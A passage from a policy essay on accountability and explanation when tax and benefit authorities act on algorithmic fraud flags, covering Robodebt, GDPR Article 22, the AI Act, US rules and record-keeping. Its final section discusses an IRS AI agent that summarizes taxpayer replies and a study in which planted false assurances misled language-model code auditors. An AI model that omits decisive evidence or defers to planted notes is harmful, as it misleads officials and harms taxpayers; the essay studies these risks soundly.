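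FSV showed officials how often a person had appeared in it before, which was a crude form of precedent. Letting officials cite only entries with a documented outcome would have been a great improvement, because it would have excluded most of the database. AF-CBA has no such rule. It needs only a label, and the ticked fraud box on about 181,000 entries could have served as one.

Michigan had useful counterexamples. Judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016. An investigator who was shown a claimant cleared because the wages came from different weeks could have noticed the flaw in averaging. But the agency had 62,784 unappealed fraud findings and only 4,955 cases resolved on appeal. A program could easily have found a fraud precedent for almost any new flag, and most of those precedents would have been wrong. No official would have read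 the explanation for findings that the computer issued alone.

**Robodebt** is the best argument for legal precedents. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal but continued the scheme. If officials had received those rulings with each new case, they would have had a legally authoritative reason to stop. A case base of past debts would have encouraged them to continue, because nearly every row would have recorded that someone with a similar mismatch owed money.

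In the US audits, precedents could have helped examiners treat claims for the same credit alike, regardless of the taxpayers' names or neighbourhoods. They would not have revealed the disparity in who was selected for audit, because returns that the IRS never audited leave no precedents.

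## Who is legally answerable for a decision based on a flag

In the Dutch cases, the fines came out of public money, and prosecutors declined to investigate the tax authority. A parent who went into debt because of a wrong fraud label could reasonably ask whether anyone had been held responsible.

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor that must explain its conduct and a forum that can demand the explanation and impose consequences. Courts, parliaments, regulators and supervisors can all be forums, though some are much weaker than others. For example, a watchdog that can only publish critical reports depends on others to act on them.

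At least five actors contribute to a decision based on a flag, and each controls something different.

| Actor | What the actor controls | Main forum | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Which records to request, and the findings in the case | Manager, appeals officer | Reversed decision, poor appraisal, discipline |
| Manager | Threshold, workload and targets | Heads of the agency, inspectors | Reassignment, dismissal |
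| Builders of the model | Training data, inputs, and what the auditor sees on the screen | The agency that buys or runs the model | Lost contract, cost of repairs |
| Agency | The procedure as a whole | Courts, data protection regulator | Cancelled decisions, compensation, fines |
| Minister | Budget, policy and proposals for new laws | Parliament | Loss of office |

The taxpayer can use only some of these forums. A tax bill is normally an act of the tax authority, so the taxpayer appeals against the authority, not the auditor. If the appeal succeeds, the authority cancels the bill, and nobody asks the manager why the threshold was so low. The model's builders owe their explanations to the authority rather than the taxpayer, and the authority may have signed a contract that keeps the model secret.

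### Blaming the last person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over the failure, and the system's reputation survives. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pointed out that years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that the autopilot gave back control at the worst possible moment.

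A tax auditor could easily end up in the same position. In the earlier example, a proper check took ten hours, but the authority had staff for only two hours per flag. If an auditor wrongly accuses a business owner after two hours, the authority can point to the auditor's signature and say the auditor should have asked for the purchase invoices, so the signature protects the authority better than it protects the taxpayer.

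The opposite worry is that nobody is answerable for the decision, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The auditor can claim to have followed the model, the builders to have only supplied a recommendation, the manager to have left the decision to the auditor, and the minister to have relied on the agency's assurances. Each of these defences is partly true. An explanation by precedent adds one more person to the chain, the colleague who decided the earlier case. That colleague may have retired, and probably never expected anyone to rely on the decision.

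A tax authority can reprimand an auditor in the same case in which the taxpayer cannot find anyone able to explain the flag. It would be fairer to hold each actor responsible for what it controls, so that the auditor answers for how the two hours were spent and the manager answers for allowing only two. The law seldom divides responsibility this way. It places most duties on the authority, and many of them depend on whether a human really made the decision.

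### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits automated decisions in Article 22. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of tax evasion as something that such a law might authorise. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.)

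The GDPR protects people, including sole traders, but not companies. A limited company whose VAT claim the authority has flagged therefore cannot rely on Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to guidance that European data protection regulators issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, human review changes that status only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A token gesture does not count, so an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve whatever the computer produces.

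The Court of Justice of the EU extended the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

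A tax office's risk score looks similar, but the judgment is hard to apply to it for two reasons. First, SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a tax authority often runs its own model and has to answer for the whole process anyway. Second, it is unclear whether opening an audit affects someone as significantly as refusing a loan. Freezing a refund probably does. If the authority withholds money as soon as the model flags a claim, the flag affects the claimant before any auditor opens the file, even if a careful review follows two months later.

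In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation like the electrician's.

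This is a problem for AF-CBA because its basic version does not use information about how the model reached its score. Even a clear AF-CBA explanation therefore does not describe the procedure "actually applied", and an authority that had to comply with the judgment would need another explanation too. However, national law may limit this right of access to protect tax collection, under Article 23 of the GDPR.

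Article 22 itself may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the rewrite could make human intervention a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the change. On 21 October, the Council announced that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package is not yet law. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate.

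### The AI Act and its gap for tax

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to override its output and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A tax authority that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

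Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the division of duties between provider and deployer does not match what is known about the causes of over-reliance. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect over-reliance. They think it plausible to read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, though its text does not mention the bias.

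A duty to enable awareness of automation bias is also rather weak. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to print a notice, and a written reminder did not reduce the bias among students in Skitka's flight simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want Article 14 read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

Proving a breach would be difficult. A single decision rarely shows automation bias, because the reviewer might have reached the same result without the flag. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would cost too much for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and check the time stamps of their decisions. More fundamentally, finding bias requires knowing the right answer, and in legal decisions the result of one procedure can be checked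 only by using another.

These duties will not apply to most tax flags. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including several in law enforcement. Under Recital 59, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law-enforcement systems. A model that picks VAT returns for an ordinary audit would therefore normally fall outside that class, but one intended for criminal tax-fraud investigations could fall within it.

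The same tax authority can run some systems that count as high-risk and others that do not. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reclaim those benefits. The Dutch childcare model would probably have been high-risk, although a tax authority ran it. The same kind of model probably would not have been high-risk if the same staff had used it on income tax returns. An accusation of fraud can harm a family just as much in either case, so it is hard to justify the distinction by the harm to people.

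The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

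Two other changes in the 2026 regulation affect tax authorities even where their models are not high-risk. First, organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it sufficiently, but only to take measures to support that understanding. Second, users of AI systems now have a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier for an authority to check lawfully whether its flags fall unequally on different groups.

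### An improper flag and a correct tax bill

On 10 December 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the tax authority may in principle correct an error in a return even if it broke data protection rules when selecting that return for a check. The court made an exception for returns selected by a criterion that violates a fundamental right, such as one that discriminates by religion or ethnic origin. Corrections to those returns may have to be cancelled.

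The ruling separates the reason for the check from the reason for the tax bill, and there is a good argument for that. The taxpayer owes the €2,000 under the tax code, and other taxpayers would have to make up the difference if a data protection error cancelled the debt. But this separation means that an authority usually keeps the revenue even when it selected the taxpayer improperly. The taxpayer's other remedies are to claim compensation or complain to the regulator.

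The exception for discrimination mainly helps people who can find out how the authority selected them. The parents in the childcare affair could not learn this from the officials handling their cases.

The Slovak Constitutional Court considered the system as a whole in its 2021 decision on eKasa, the online cash registers that send businesses' sales data to the tax authority. Kuźniacki and Hadwick (2023) write in *(Non)Natural Born Killers of XAI in Tax Law* that the court prescribed transparency, auditing and explainability as safeguards. They see transparency as preventive, because it tells taxpayers in advance what tools the authority uses, and explainability as a remedy, because it helps taxpayers contest a result. In their view, an authority that discloses little beforehand has to explain more in court. Those later explanations don't help taxpayers who never go to court, including most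 people with a small tax bill.

### What a taxpayer can challenge in the United States

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats an AI system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an official sign the decision, as it might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

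Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor the results, train staff and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. After that, they had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

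Whether an IRS flag meets the definition depends on what the agency counts as the decision. A risk score may well be a principal basis for opening an audit, but the final tax bill should rest on the taxpayer's records. The memorandum is an instruction from one part of the government to another, so a taxpayer cannot sue merely because the IRS has ignored it. The IRS answers for that to the budget office, Congress or an inspector.

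Courts offer taxpayers little help in challenging how a return was selected for audit. Since *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), the Tax Court has generally refused to examine the IRS's motives or internal procedure in issuing a notice of deficiency, the document in which the agency formally claims more tax. This is because the court hears the evidence afresh and decides what the taxpayer owes. It may make an exception for substantial evidence of unconstitutional conduct.

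Evidence of discriminatory selection is hard to get. The tax code allows the IRS to withhold its standards for selecting returns if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. A taxpayer with one audit letter could not reproduce the research that measured the racial disparity in IRS audits, which required data on a great many returns. Even with proof of unequal results, a taxpayer who suspects racial discrimination must generally also show intent.

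US law is stricter about accusing a taxpayer of fraud than about selecting a return for audit. Fraud carries a higher standard of proof, and the auditor's immediate supervisor must personally approve a fraud penalty in writing. Courts have cancelled penalties because this approval was late or missing. The requirement makes one manager answerable by name, though a supervisor can sign as mechanically as an auditor can. Oddly, the same statute requires no such approval for a penalty that a computer calculates automatically, so managers are less answerable for penalties that involved no human judgement.

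### Three auditors with the same claim

These rules are easier to compare in one example. The VAT claim *f*, for a refund of 40% of turnover, now comes from a sole trader in an EU country where no law authorises fully automated fraud decisions. The model predicts fraud and the program cites claim A. Three auditors, Nora, Piet and Ruth, each handle a claim like this.

Nora signs off on every flag. In each decision, she writes that the system identified the claim as fraudulent and that the authority therefore refuses the refund. She has the power to disagree but never does, so the decision is in substance automated, and Article 22 probably forbids it. The decision also breaches the duty to give reasons, which in most countries requires officials to state the facts and the law behind a decision. Górski and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have rejected "computer says no"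 as a reason.

The trader would have trouble proving what Nora did from this one decision, because a diligent auditor might also have refused the refund. Her record would be much stronger evidence. In the earlier table, even a weak reviewer who cleared only 30% of the wrong flags upheld about 73% of all flags. Such a reviewer would have about a 0.2% chance (0.73^20) of upholding 20 flags in a row, and Nora has upheld hundreds. Her manager can see this in the case system and should be answerable for not acting on it.

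Piet copies the cited precedent into the decision. He writes that an earlier claim was fraudulent, and that this one has a larger refund share, a newer business and more late filings, which together outweigh its better invoice match. An appeals officer would find his text much more respectable than Nora's. But if Piet copies whatever the program gives him, he relies on it for both the prediction and the argument in its favour. He then has no more influence on the result than Nora does, and Article 22 should apply to both.

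His reasons also fail. The trader is entitled to the refund if the purchases were real and the other legal conditions are met, and nothing about claim A shows whether this trader bought the equipment. Kuźniacki, Almada and colleagues (2022), in *Towards eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Tax Law*, add that the stated reasons must reflect the real motives for a decision. Piet acted because the model had flagged the claim, but the reason he gave was a comparison that the program made afterwards.

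EU law also limits the use of findings from other cases. In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), a tax authority had relied on its findings against a company's suppliers. The Court of Justice allowed this only if the company could see the evidence from the related cases on which the authority relied, and could effectively dispute the findings. Claim A is only similar to the trader's case, not related to it. If Piet wants to use it against the trader, the trader has a strong argument for seeing the evidence behind it. That evidence may be another taxpayer's confidential file, or just four numbers and a label.

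Ruth reads the flag and the precedent, then asks for the purchase invoices. She finds that two suppliers had closed before the dates on their invoices. The trader says a broker supplied the equipment but cannot name the broker or show a payment. Ruth records the trader's account and why she does not believe it, and refuses the refund under the rule that the business must have made the purchases. Before she alleges fraud, she sets out separately why the trader must have known that the invoices were false.

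Article 22 should not apply to the auditor's decision, because she would have approved the refund if the invoices had been real. Her reasons could still be wrong, for example if a supplier had reopened under another name, but the trader knows exactly what to dispute and an appeals officer can check it. Under the Dutch ruling, her decision would normally stand even if the authority had broken data protection rules in selecting the claim.

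One way to tell the three apart is to remove every mention of the flag and the precedents from each decision and read what is left. Nothing is left of Nora's decision. Piet's still contains four figures about the trader's business, none of them unlawful. Ruth's still supports the refusal. The test can fail, since Piet could add a sentence about invoices he never opened, but that would be a false statement in an official file, and a forum can hold him personally to account for it.

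In the United States, Nora's decision could stand for longer. The taxpayer usually bears the burden of proof in a dispute over the amount of tax, so a taxpayer with poor records might lose even if the auditor had found nothing. But the IRS should lose on a fraud penalty, because it would have to prove intent and neither Nora nor Piet has any evidence of it.

Ruth cannot answer for an unfair selection because she could not detect it from her own files. The builders and the agency control the selection, and a court that reviews only her findings will never question them.

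### Does tax need its own standard of explanation?

Kuźniacki and colleagues argue that existing laws do not set a minimum standard for explaining AI in tax, and that there should be one. Private companies usually have to explain a decision only when a specific law requires it, whereas a tax authority must always justify its decisions. Their constitutional argument starts from the principle of no taxation without representation. Only a statute can impose a tax, and it must do so precisely and predictably. If nobody can explain how an authority applies the statute, nobody can tell whether it applies it arbitrarily. They conclude that tax authorities should not use unexplainable systems, even to choose whom to inspect.

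They would require more explanation where officials have more discretion. If an exemption depends on a company having held 10% of another company's shares for two years, the authority only has to say whether the company met those conditions. A finding that a transaction abused the law depends on judgement, so the authority must set out its reasoning in detail. Fraud is closer to abuse of law because it depends on intent.

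Tax authorities say they have to keep their selection rules secret. If an authority published its model, dishonest electricians could work out which vehicle costs would pass without review, and the model would flag fewer dishonest taxpayers. German law prohibits the authority from publishing details of its risk system if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, but it also requires officials to examine the returns the system picks out and a sufficient number chosen at random.

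Secrecy affects taxpayers unequally. Kuźniacki and colleagues point out that a large consultancy can compare its clients' cases, work out what triggers an audit, and sell that knowledge. A self-employed electrician cannot afford it. Secrecy can also go much further than is needed to prevent evasion. Poland's STIR system gives each business a risk indicator, which the tax authority can use to block the business's bank account or cancel its VAT registration. The authority does not disclose the algorithms even to the courts.

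Kuźniacki and Hadwick argue that openness does no harm, citing France and Belgium, where they say enforcement has not suffered. A French regulation names the data sources for the tax authority's fraud-detection system and describes several of its tools, and a Belgian law of 2012 also names some tools and their purposes. Kuźniacki and Hadwick do not compare fraud before and after these laws, however, and naming a tool reveals much less than publishing its thresholds. The examples support telling taxpayers which data and systems an authority uses, but they do not show that it could safely publish the model.

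One compromise is to give courts more information than taxpayers. Kuźniacki and colleagues would let a court see the training data and the weight of each input, while the taxpayer would get an explanation of the decision and of why the authority preferred it to plausible alternatives. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where the company had to show the disputed information to the court or regulator, which would then decide how much the customer could see. Judges may not understand a model, but Kuźniacki and Hadwick note that they can appoint experts, as they do when a case requires DNA sequencing.

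Some objections to a special standard are sensible. The duty to give reasons already applies to every tax decision, with or without a model, and Nora is already in breach of it. Górski and colleagues support explanations but concede that they are not sufficient as legal justifications. They also cite research in which both SHAP and LIME failed to reveal the real basis of a model designed to deceive them. An authority could meet a standard that required only such an explanation and still mislead the taxpayer. Independent audits of the model would be more reliable, but they are expensive, and the auditing firms may grow too close to the agencies that pay them.

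A requirement to explain every selection is too broad if it means giving each taxpayer a reason based on their own return. Random audits have no such reason, yet they are among the best protections against a biased case base. It makes more sense to require an authority to show that its selection method is lawful and does not discriminate, and to require individual reasons only for the decisions that follow, including freezing a refund.

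The best argument for a special standard is that the AI Act, through recital 59, leaves most administrative tax systems outside its high-risk rules, and company taxpayers cannot use Article 22 of the GDPR either. Kuźniacki and colleagues wrote before the Act was final. A short rule for tax could require the authority to disclose that a model selected the case, to justify any adverse decision with reasons that do not depend on the flag, and to let a court inspect the model. The authority could still keep the threshold secret, and it would lose little except the option of deciding cases as Nora and Piet do.

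## What must be recorded and disclosed for a decision to be checked

Some things have to go into the file on the day of the decision, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. If the authority has since replaced the model and kept no copy, a court that is allowed to inspect it will learn little. Similarly, if Ruth looked up the suppliers but saved nothing, a judge two years later has only her word for it, and her file looks much like Nora's.

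| What the file should contain | Failure it can expose | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, threshold and model version | A faulty or outdated model, or a flag that appeared only because a manager lowered the threshold | Supervisor, court |
| What the auditor saw, and in what order | Missing or misleading information, or a conclusion formed after a glance at the score | Supervisor, court |
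| Precedents the program cited, and the best ones it left out | Cherry-picking, or reliance on a case that someone later corrected | Supervisor, court, taxpayer |
| Evidence the auditor gathered after the flag | A decision with nothing behind it except the flag | Supervisor, court, taxpayer |
| The auditor's reasons | Copied text, or a comparison that stands in for a legal ground | Supervisor, court, taxpayer |
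| Time spent on each step | Approval in bulk, or a workload that made checking impossible | Supervisor, court |

The taxpayer's copy would leave out the threshold, which could help people evade tax, and anything that identifies the taxpayers in the precedents.

Recording the model version matters most when an error affects many decisions. Suppose the authority discovers that version 4.2 counted invoices as unmatched whenever a supplier filed late. If every file records the version, staff can list the affected decisions in an afternoon and reopen them. Without that record, they have to wait for complaints or reopen every decision.

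Precedents need more care because the case base keeps changing. If the auditor of claim *f* saw the conditional text about A and the authority added B afterwards, an appeals officer who reran the program a year later would see a much firmer explanation than the auditor saw. So the file needs the exact text the auditor saw and the date of the case base used to produce it. It can't list every precedent the program left out, but it could include the strongest precedent for the opposite outcome and the outcomes of the 20 or so most similar claims.

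The time spent on a case is the easiest item to misread. Three minutes is too short to read 20 invoices, but a file left open for three hours doesn't show that the auditor read them, since the auditor may have been at lunch. The order of events is harder to fake. If the refusal was entered at 10:05 and the auditor first opened the invoices at 10:20, the invoices did not lead to the refusal. Managers should not use these logs for performance targets, or auditors will learn to work in ways that improve their recorded times.

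A supervisor can check a random sample of files instead of reading them all. If one decision in ten was signed without a review, a sample of 30 files has a 96% chance of including at least one such decision (1 − 0.9³⁰). To recognize it, the supervisor has to open the evidence in each sampled file, not just the summary page.

Records can also do harm. Much of the damage from the FSV blacklist came from suspicions that stayed on it after officials had cleared people. A file about a wrong flag should state plainly that the flag was wrong, and the authority should delete the file when the time for appeals and audits has passed.

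### Two files for the same refund claim

Claim *f* needs a few more invented facts. The trader had a turnover of €50,000, charged €10,000 of VAT on sales and paid €30,000 on purchases, and so claims a refund of €20,000, or 40% of turnover. There are 20 purchase invoices, of which 12 match the suppliers' records. This is a file that repeats the flag and its precedent:

> Claim *f*, for a refund of €20,000, was refused as fraudulent. The system identified the claim as high-risk. The claim resembles claim A, which was fraudulent. The refund is a larger share of turnover than in claim A (40% against 35%), the business is newer (5 months against 8) and it has more late filings (2 against 1). These points outweigh the better invoice match (60% against 55%). The auditor has reviewed the case and agrees.

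Every figure in it is correct. The trader could dispute it only by arguing about claim A, whose file the trader has never seen. Only the last sentence indicates that a person was involved, and a program could have filled it in.

The next file reaches the same outcome.

> The authority refused the €20,000 refund in claim *f* and found fraud. Model version 4.2 scored the claim 0.74 on 2 September, above the threshold of 0.60, and the authority has withheld the refund since then. On 4 September the auditor read the return and noted that new equipment could explain the refund, then opened the score, claim A (fraud) and claim C (cleared). The decision relies on none of these three. Eight of the 20 invoices had no match, but two of them now match because their supplier had filed late. The other six, dated June, are for two machines and carry €20,000 of VAT. The business register (copy attached)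 shows that both suppliers closed before May, and the trader's bank statements show no payment for the machines. The auditor visited the workshop on 18 September and found neither machine there. The trader said that a broker supplied the machines for cash and later took them back, but could not name the broker or produce a receipt. In the trader's favour, new businesses often buy equipment, and 14 of the 20 invoices are in order. VAT is refundable only on purchases that the business made, and the evidence does not show that it bought the machines. Without them, VAT on purchases is €10,000, the same as VAT on sales, so no refund is due. The fraud finding rests on the trader's conduct: the trader works alone and would have known whether two machines had arrived, but claimed the VAT on them and gave an account that no document supports. The late filings and the resemblance to claim A are not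 evidence of intent. The review took 9 hours 40 minutes, including the visit, and the supervisor opened the register copies and bank statements before approving the fraud finding.

The trader now knows to bring the broker's name, a photograph of the machines in the workshop, or proof that a supplier was still trading in June to an appeal. The fraud finding and the refund are separate decisions, so an appeals officer who believed that a dishonest broker had cheated the trader might cancel the finding and still refuse the refund.

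The file includes claim C even though it did not help the authority. The trader's lawyer can ask why an auditor cleared a newer business with a larger refund share, and the authority must be able to answer.

A language model could write the longer file in seconds, including the account of the visit, so well-written reasons are becoming poor evidence that a person thought about the case. An appeals officer would do better to check records outside the text, such as the register entry, the bank statements and the log of when the auditor opened them.

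### What TIGTA found in the IRS's own files

The IRS has trouble showing how it checked its models, which is an easier task than documenting thousands of separate decisions. TIGTA examined this in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a report issued on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. For five uses of AI, TIGTA compared the documents in the impact assessments that White House memorandum M-25-21 requires.

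*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of the five AI use cases had documents describing how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had none. Managers in the research unit told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that staff had done the checks. They agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority. TIGTA warned that without written procedures the agency might get inaccurate, biased or unreliable results from its models.

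Five uses are far too few to estimate a rate for an agency with hundreds. The managers may also be right that the checks took place. But without a written record, an inspector cannot tell whether a check was done, and a taxpayer's lawyer would have even less to go on.

TIGTA recommended standard procedures for assessing data quality and a written record of whether the data suit their purpose. The IRS agreed and said it had already made these changes. TIGTA also told the agency to follow the White House's risk rules for high-impact uses. The IRS agreed to that too, and said it would complete impact assessments of the high-impact systems already in operation by November 2026. Agencies were supposed to comply by April of that year, so unless the IRS had waivers, it was planning to run some of these systems for seven months without the required assessments.

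GAO had earlier found similar gaps in the records of a pilot that used AI to choose returns for the National Research Program, the source of the IRS's random audits. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes GAO's concern that the agency could lose knowledge of how the models worked and apply them inconsistently. The research unit has since lost many of the people who supported its AI work, and probably whatever knowledge they had not written down. The gaps also matter because these audits are the best available check on whether flags and past labels are right, and their value depends on knowing exactly how the agency drew the sample.

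### Elsbury and the right to know whether AI is in use

TIGTA and GAO can demand documents from inside government, while a British case tested how much an outsider can find out. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a tax specialist, asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, about its use of generative AI in checking claims for research and development tax relief. He used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request information held by a public body.

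HMRC first replied that it held the information but would not release it, because doing so could harm tax collection. It then refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Information Commissioner, who oversees the Act, sided with HMRC, but the First-tier Tribunal disagreed in *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025). It found that the Commissioner had given too much weight to an unproven risk of helping fraudsters and too little to transparency. It also thought the refusal encouraged people to believe that HMRC was using AI on their claims, which could damage trust and put honest businesses off claiming the relief.

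The tribunal ordered HMRC to confirm or deny by 18 September 2025 whether it held the information. If HMRC held it, HMRC then had to release it or give a valid reason for withholding it, so the order did not entitle Elsbury to see how any system worked.

The tribunal was right to separate the two questions, because a fraudster gains very little from learning that a tax office uses a language model but might gain a lot from learning its thresholds. However, this route is nearly useless for a taxpayer with a live dispute. The deadline came 21 months after the request, while a taxpayer normally has 30 days to appeal against a UK tax decision. An answer about a whole team also does not show whether a program wrote one particular letter. The tax office could settle that with almost no effort by adding a line to the decision itself. Other tribunals do not have to follow the ruling, since First-tier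 decisions bind only the parties.

### An AI agent that builds the case

The record becomes more important when software stands between the official and the taxpayer's evidence. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports such a plan, described on 13 November 2026 by Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's return integrity work. Machine-learning models already pick out unusual returns, which the IRS sorts and compares with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud. The new agent would then organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends in, "build a case", and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said that humans would still make the judgments.

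The agent could save auditors a lot of time. In the earlier example, 70 auditors had 115,500 working hours a year and a proper check took ten hours, so they could properly check 11,550 of the 57,500 flagged returns. If correspondence and reading took four of those ten hours and the agent did all of it, they could check 19,250. Honest people would also get their withheld refunds sooner. The Treasury has a lot at stake too. Bracken cites a GAO estimate that tax fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year.

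But the reply is also where an auditor first sees evidence that the model did not have. The researcher Kerry Thornhill gives an example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). The IRS holds a woman's return for identity checks. She sends her lease, a household bill and a letter from her employer to show that she has moved. The AI agent summarizes these as "address documents provided". An IRS employee reads the summary and keeps the hold, and the woman cannot tell whether anyone saw her employer's letter.

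Proofreading would not catch the problem, because nothing in that summary is false. Similar summaries could omit the date on a contract, the taxpayer's admission of a mistake, or a request for more time. A summary can also make a hesitant answer sound confident, which could hurt the taxpayer in a case about intent.

Even a low rate of omission could affect many cases. If the agent left the decisive document out of its summaries of 3% of replies, and all 49,500 honest people with flagged returns sent such a document, officials would receive summaries that omitted it in 1,485 of those people's cases. The authority could measure the rate by having staff read a random sample of replies without the summaries, list the facts that matter, and then check whether the summaries include them. With a sample of 300 replies and a true rate of 3%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points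 either way.

The agent would also read the flag and might simply agree with it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) examines a comparable situation in software security, in which language models looked for weaknesses in code with the help of notes from another program. Liu and Gao planted false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms that an existing check was missing. Across 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, false assurances reduced the detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. When given a false alarm, the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

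A tax flag is a kind of alarm, so this is mildly encouraging for honest taxpayers. The agent might be worse at questioning reassuring data, such as a supplier's record that confirms a fake invoice. The comparison is also limited because the code contained everything needed to refute the alarm, while a taxpayer's reply may lack the proof, which could be in a document nobody has requested yet.

In a smaller preliminary test, Liu and Gao found that one model's statements about the code were nearly always correct, and that its mistakes were omissions and errors of judgement. With a checklist, it judged only five or six of 30 pairs of programs correctly, compared with 10 without any notes, because it tended to declare code safe once it had worked through the list. In the main study, instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more sceptical. Having models check each note against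 the code in a separate step raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

For the IRS agent, a separate step could compare each sentence of the summary with the page it came from. Listing the pages that the summary does not mention, and showing the employee those first, would be just as useful. Reading them would use some of the hours the agent saves. If it took one hour per case, the 70 auditors could check 16,500 returns instead of 19,250, which is still far more than they could check without the agent.

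Thornhill points out that the news report on the pilot does not establish whether employees will get the original pages, whether the IRS will keep the summaries and record which version of the tool produced them, how it will detect omissions, or whether it will tell taxpayers about the agent. It is also unclear whether the agent has been used on a real case. Clifford also described the IRS as 99% accurate in stopping attempted identity-theft refund fraud. It is unclear exactly what that figure measures, and readers cannot tell from it how many honest people had their refunds held.

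Clifford gave no date for wider use and said the agent would first have to be tested and proven. IRS policy requires independent review of high-impact AI uses, but a senior official can certify high-impact pilots that skip one or more minimum safeguards. The IRS has not made public whether this pilot counts as high-impact or has such a certificate. The agency's record with simpler tools is a reason to ask for the test results. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, in CPA Practice Advisor, reports that a TIGTA review of chatbots in the IRS's collection service identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the automated chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise the input. TIGTA also recommended a process for checking that the chat data were accurate and complete. If the IRS lacks reliable data on its chatbots, it would find it hard to prove that an AI agent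 leaves out nothing important.

### A Dutch tool that answers questions about rules

The Dutch tax authority has tried a different design for decisions that follow from fixed rules. It already used a system called ALEF to turn legislation into rules that legal experts can read and a computer can run. Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain*, added a tool that lets staff ask questions about the results. Three of the four researchers worked at the tax authority.

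They demonstrated the tool on tax interest, which people owe when they pay late. The tool stores the rules, the data and the links between them as a network. When a taxpayer asks why they have to pay interest, support staff put the question to the tool. It shows the rule that applied, a link to the law behind it, the conditions the case met (for example, that at least one payment was overdue) and a diagram that traces the result back to the input. Staff can also ask which personal data the system used and what else it decided.

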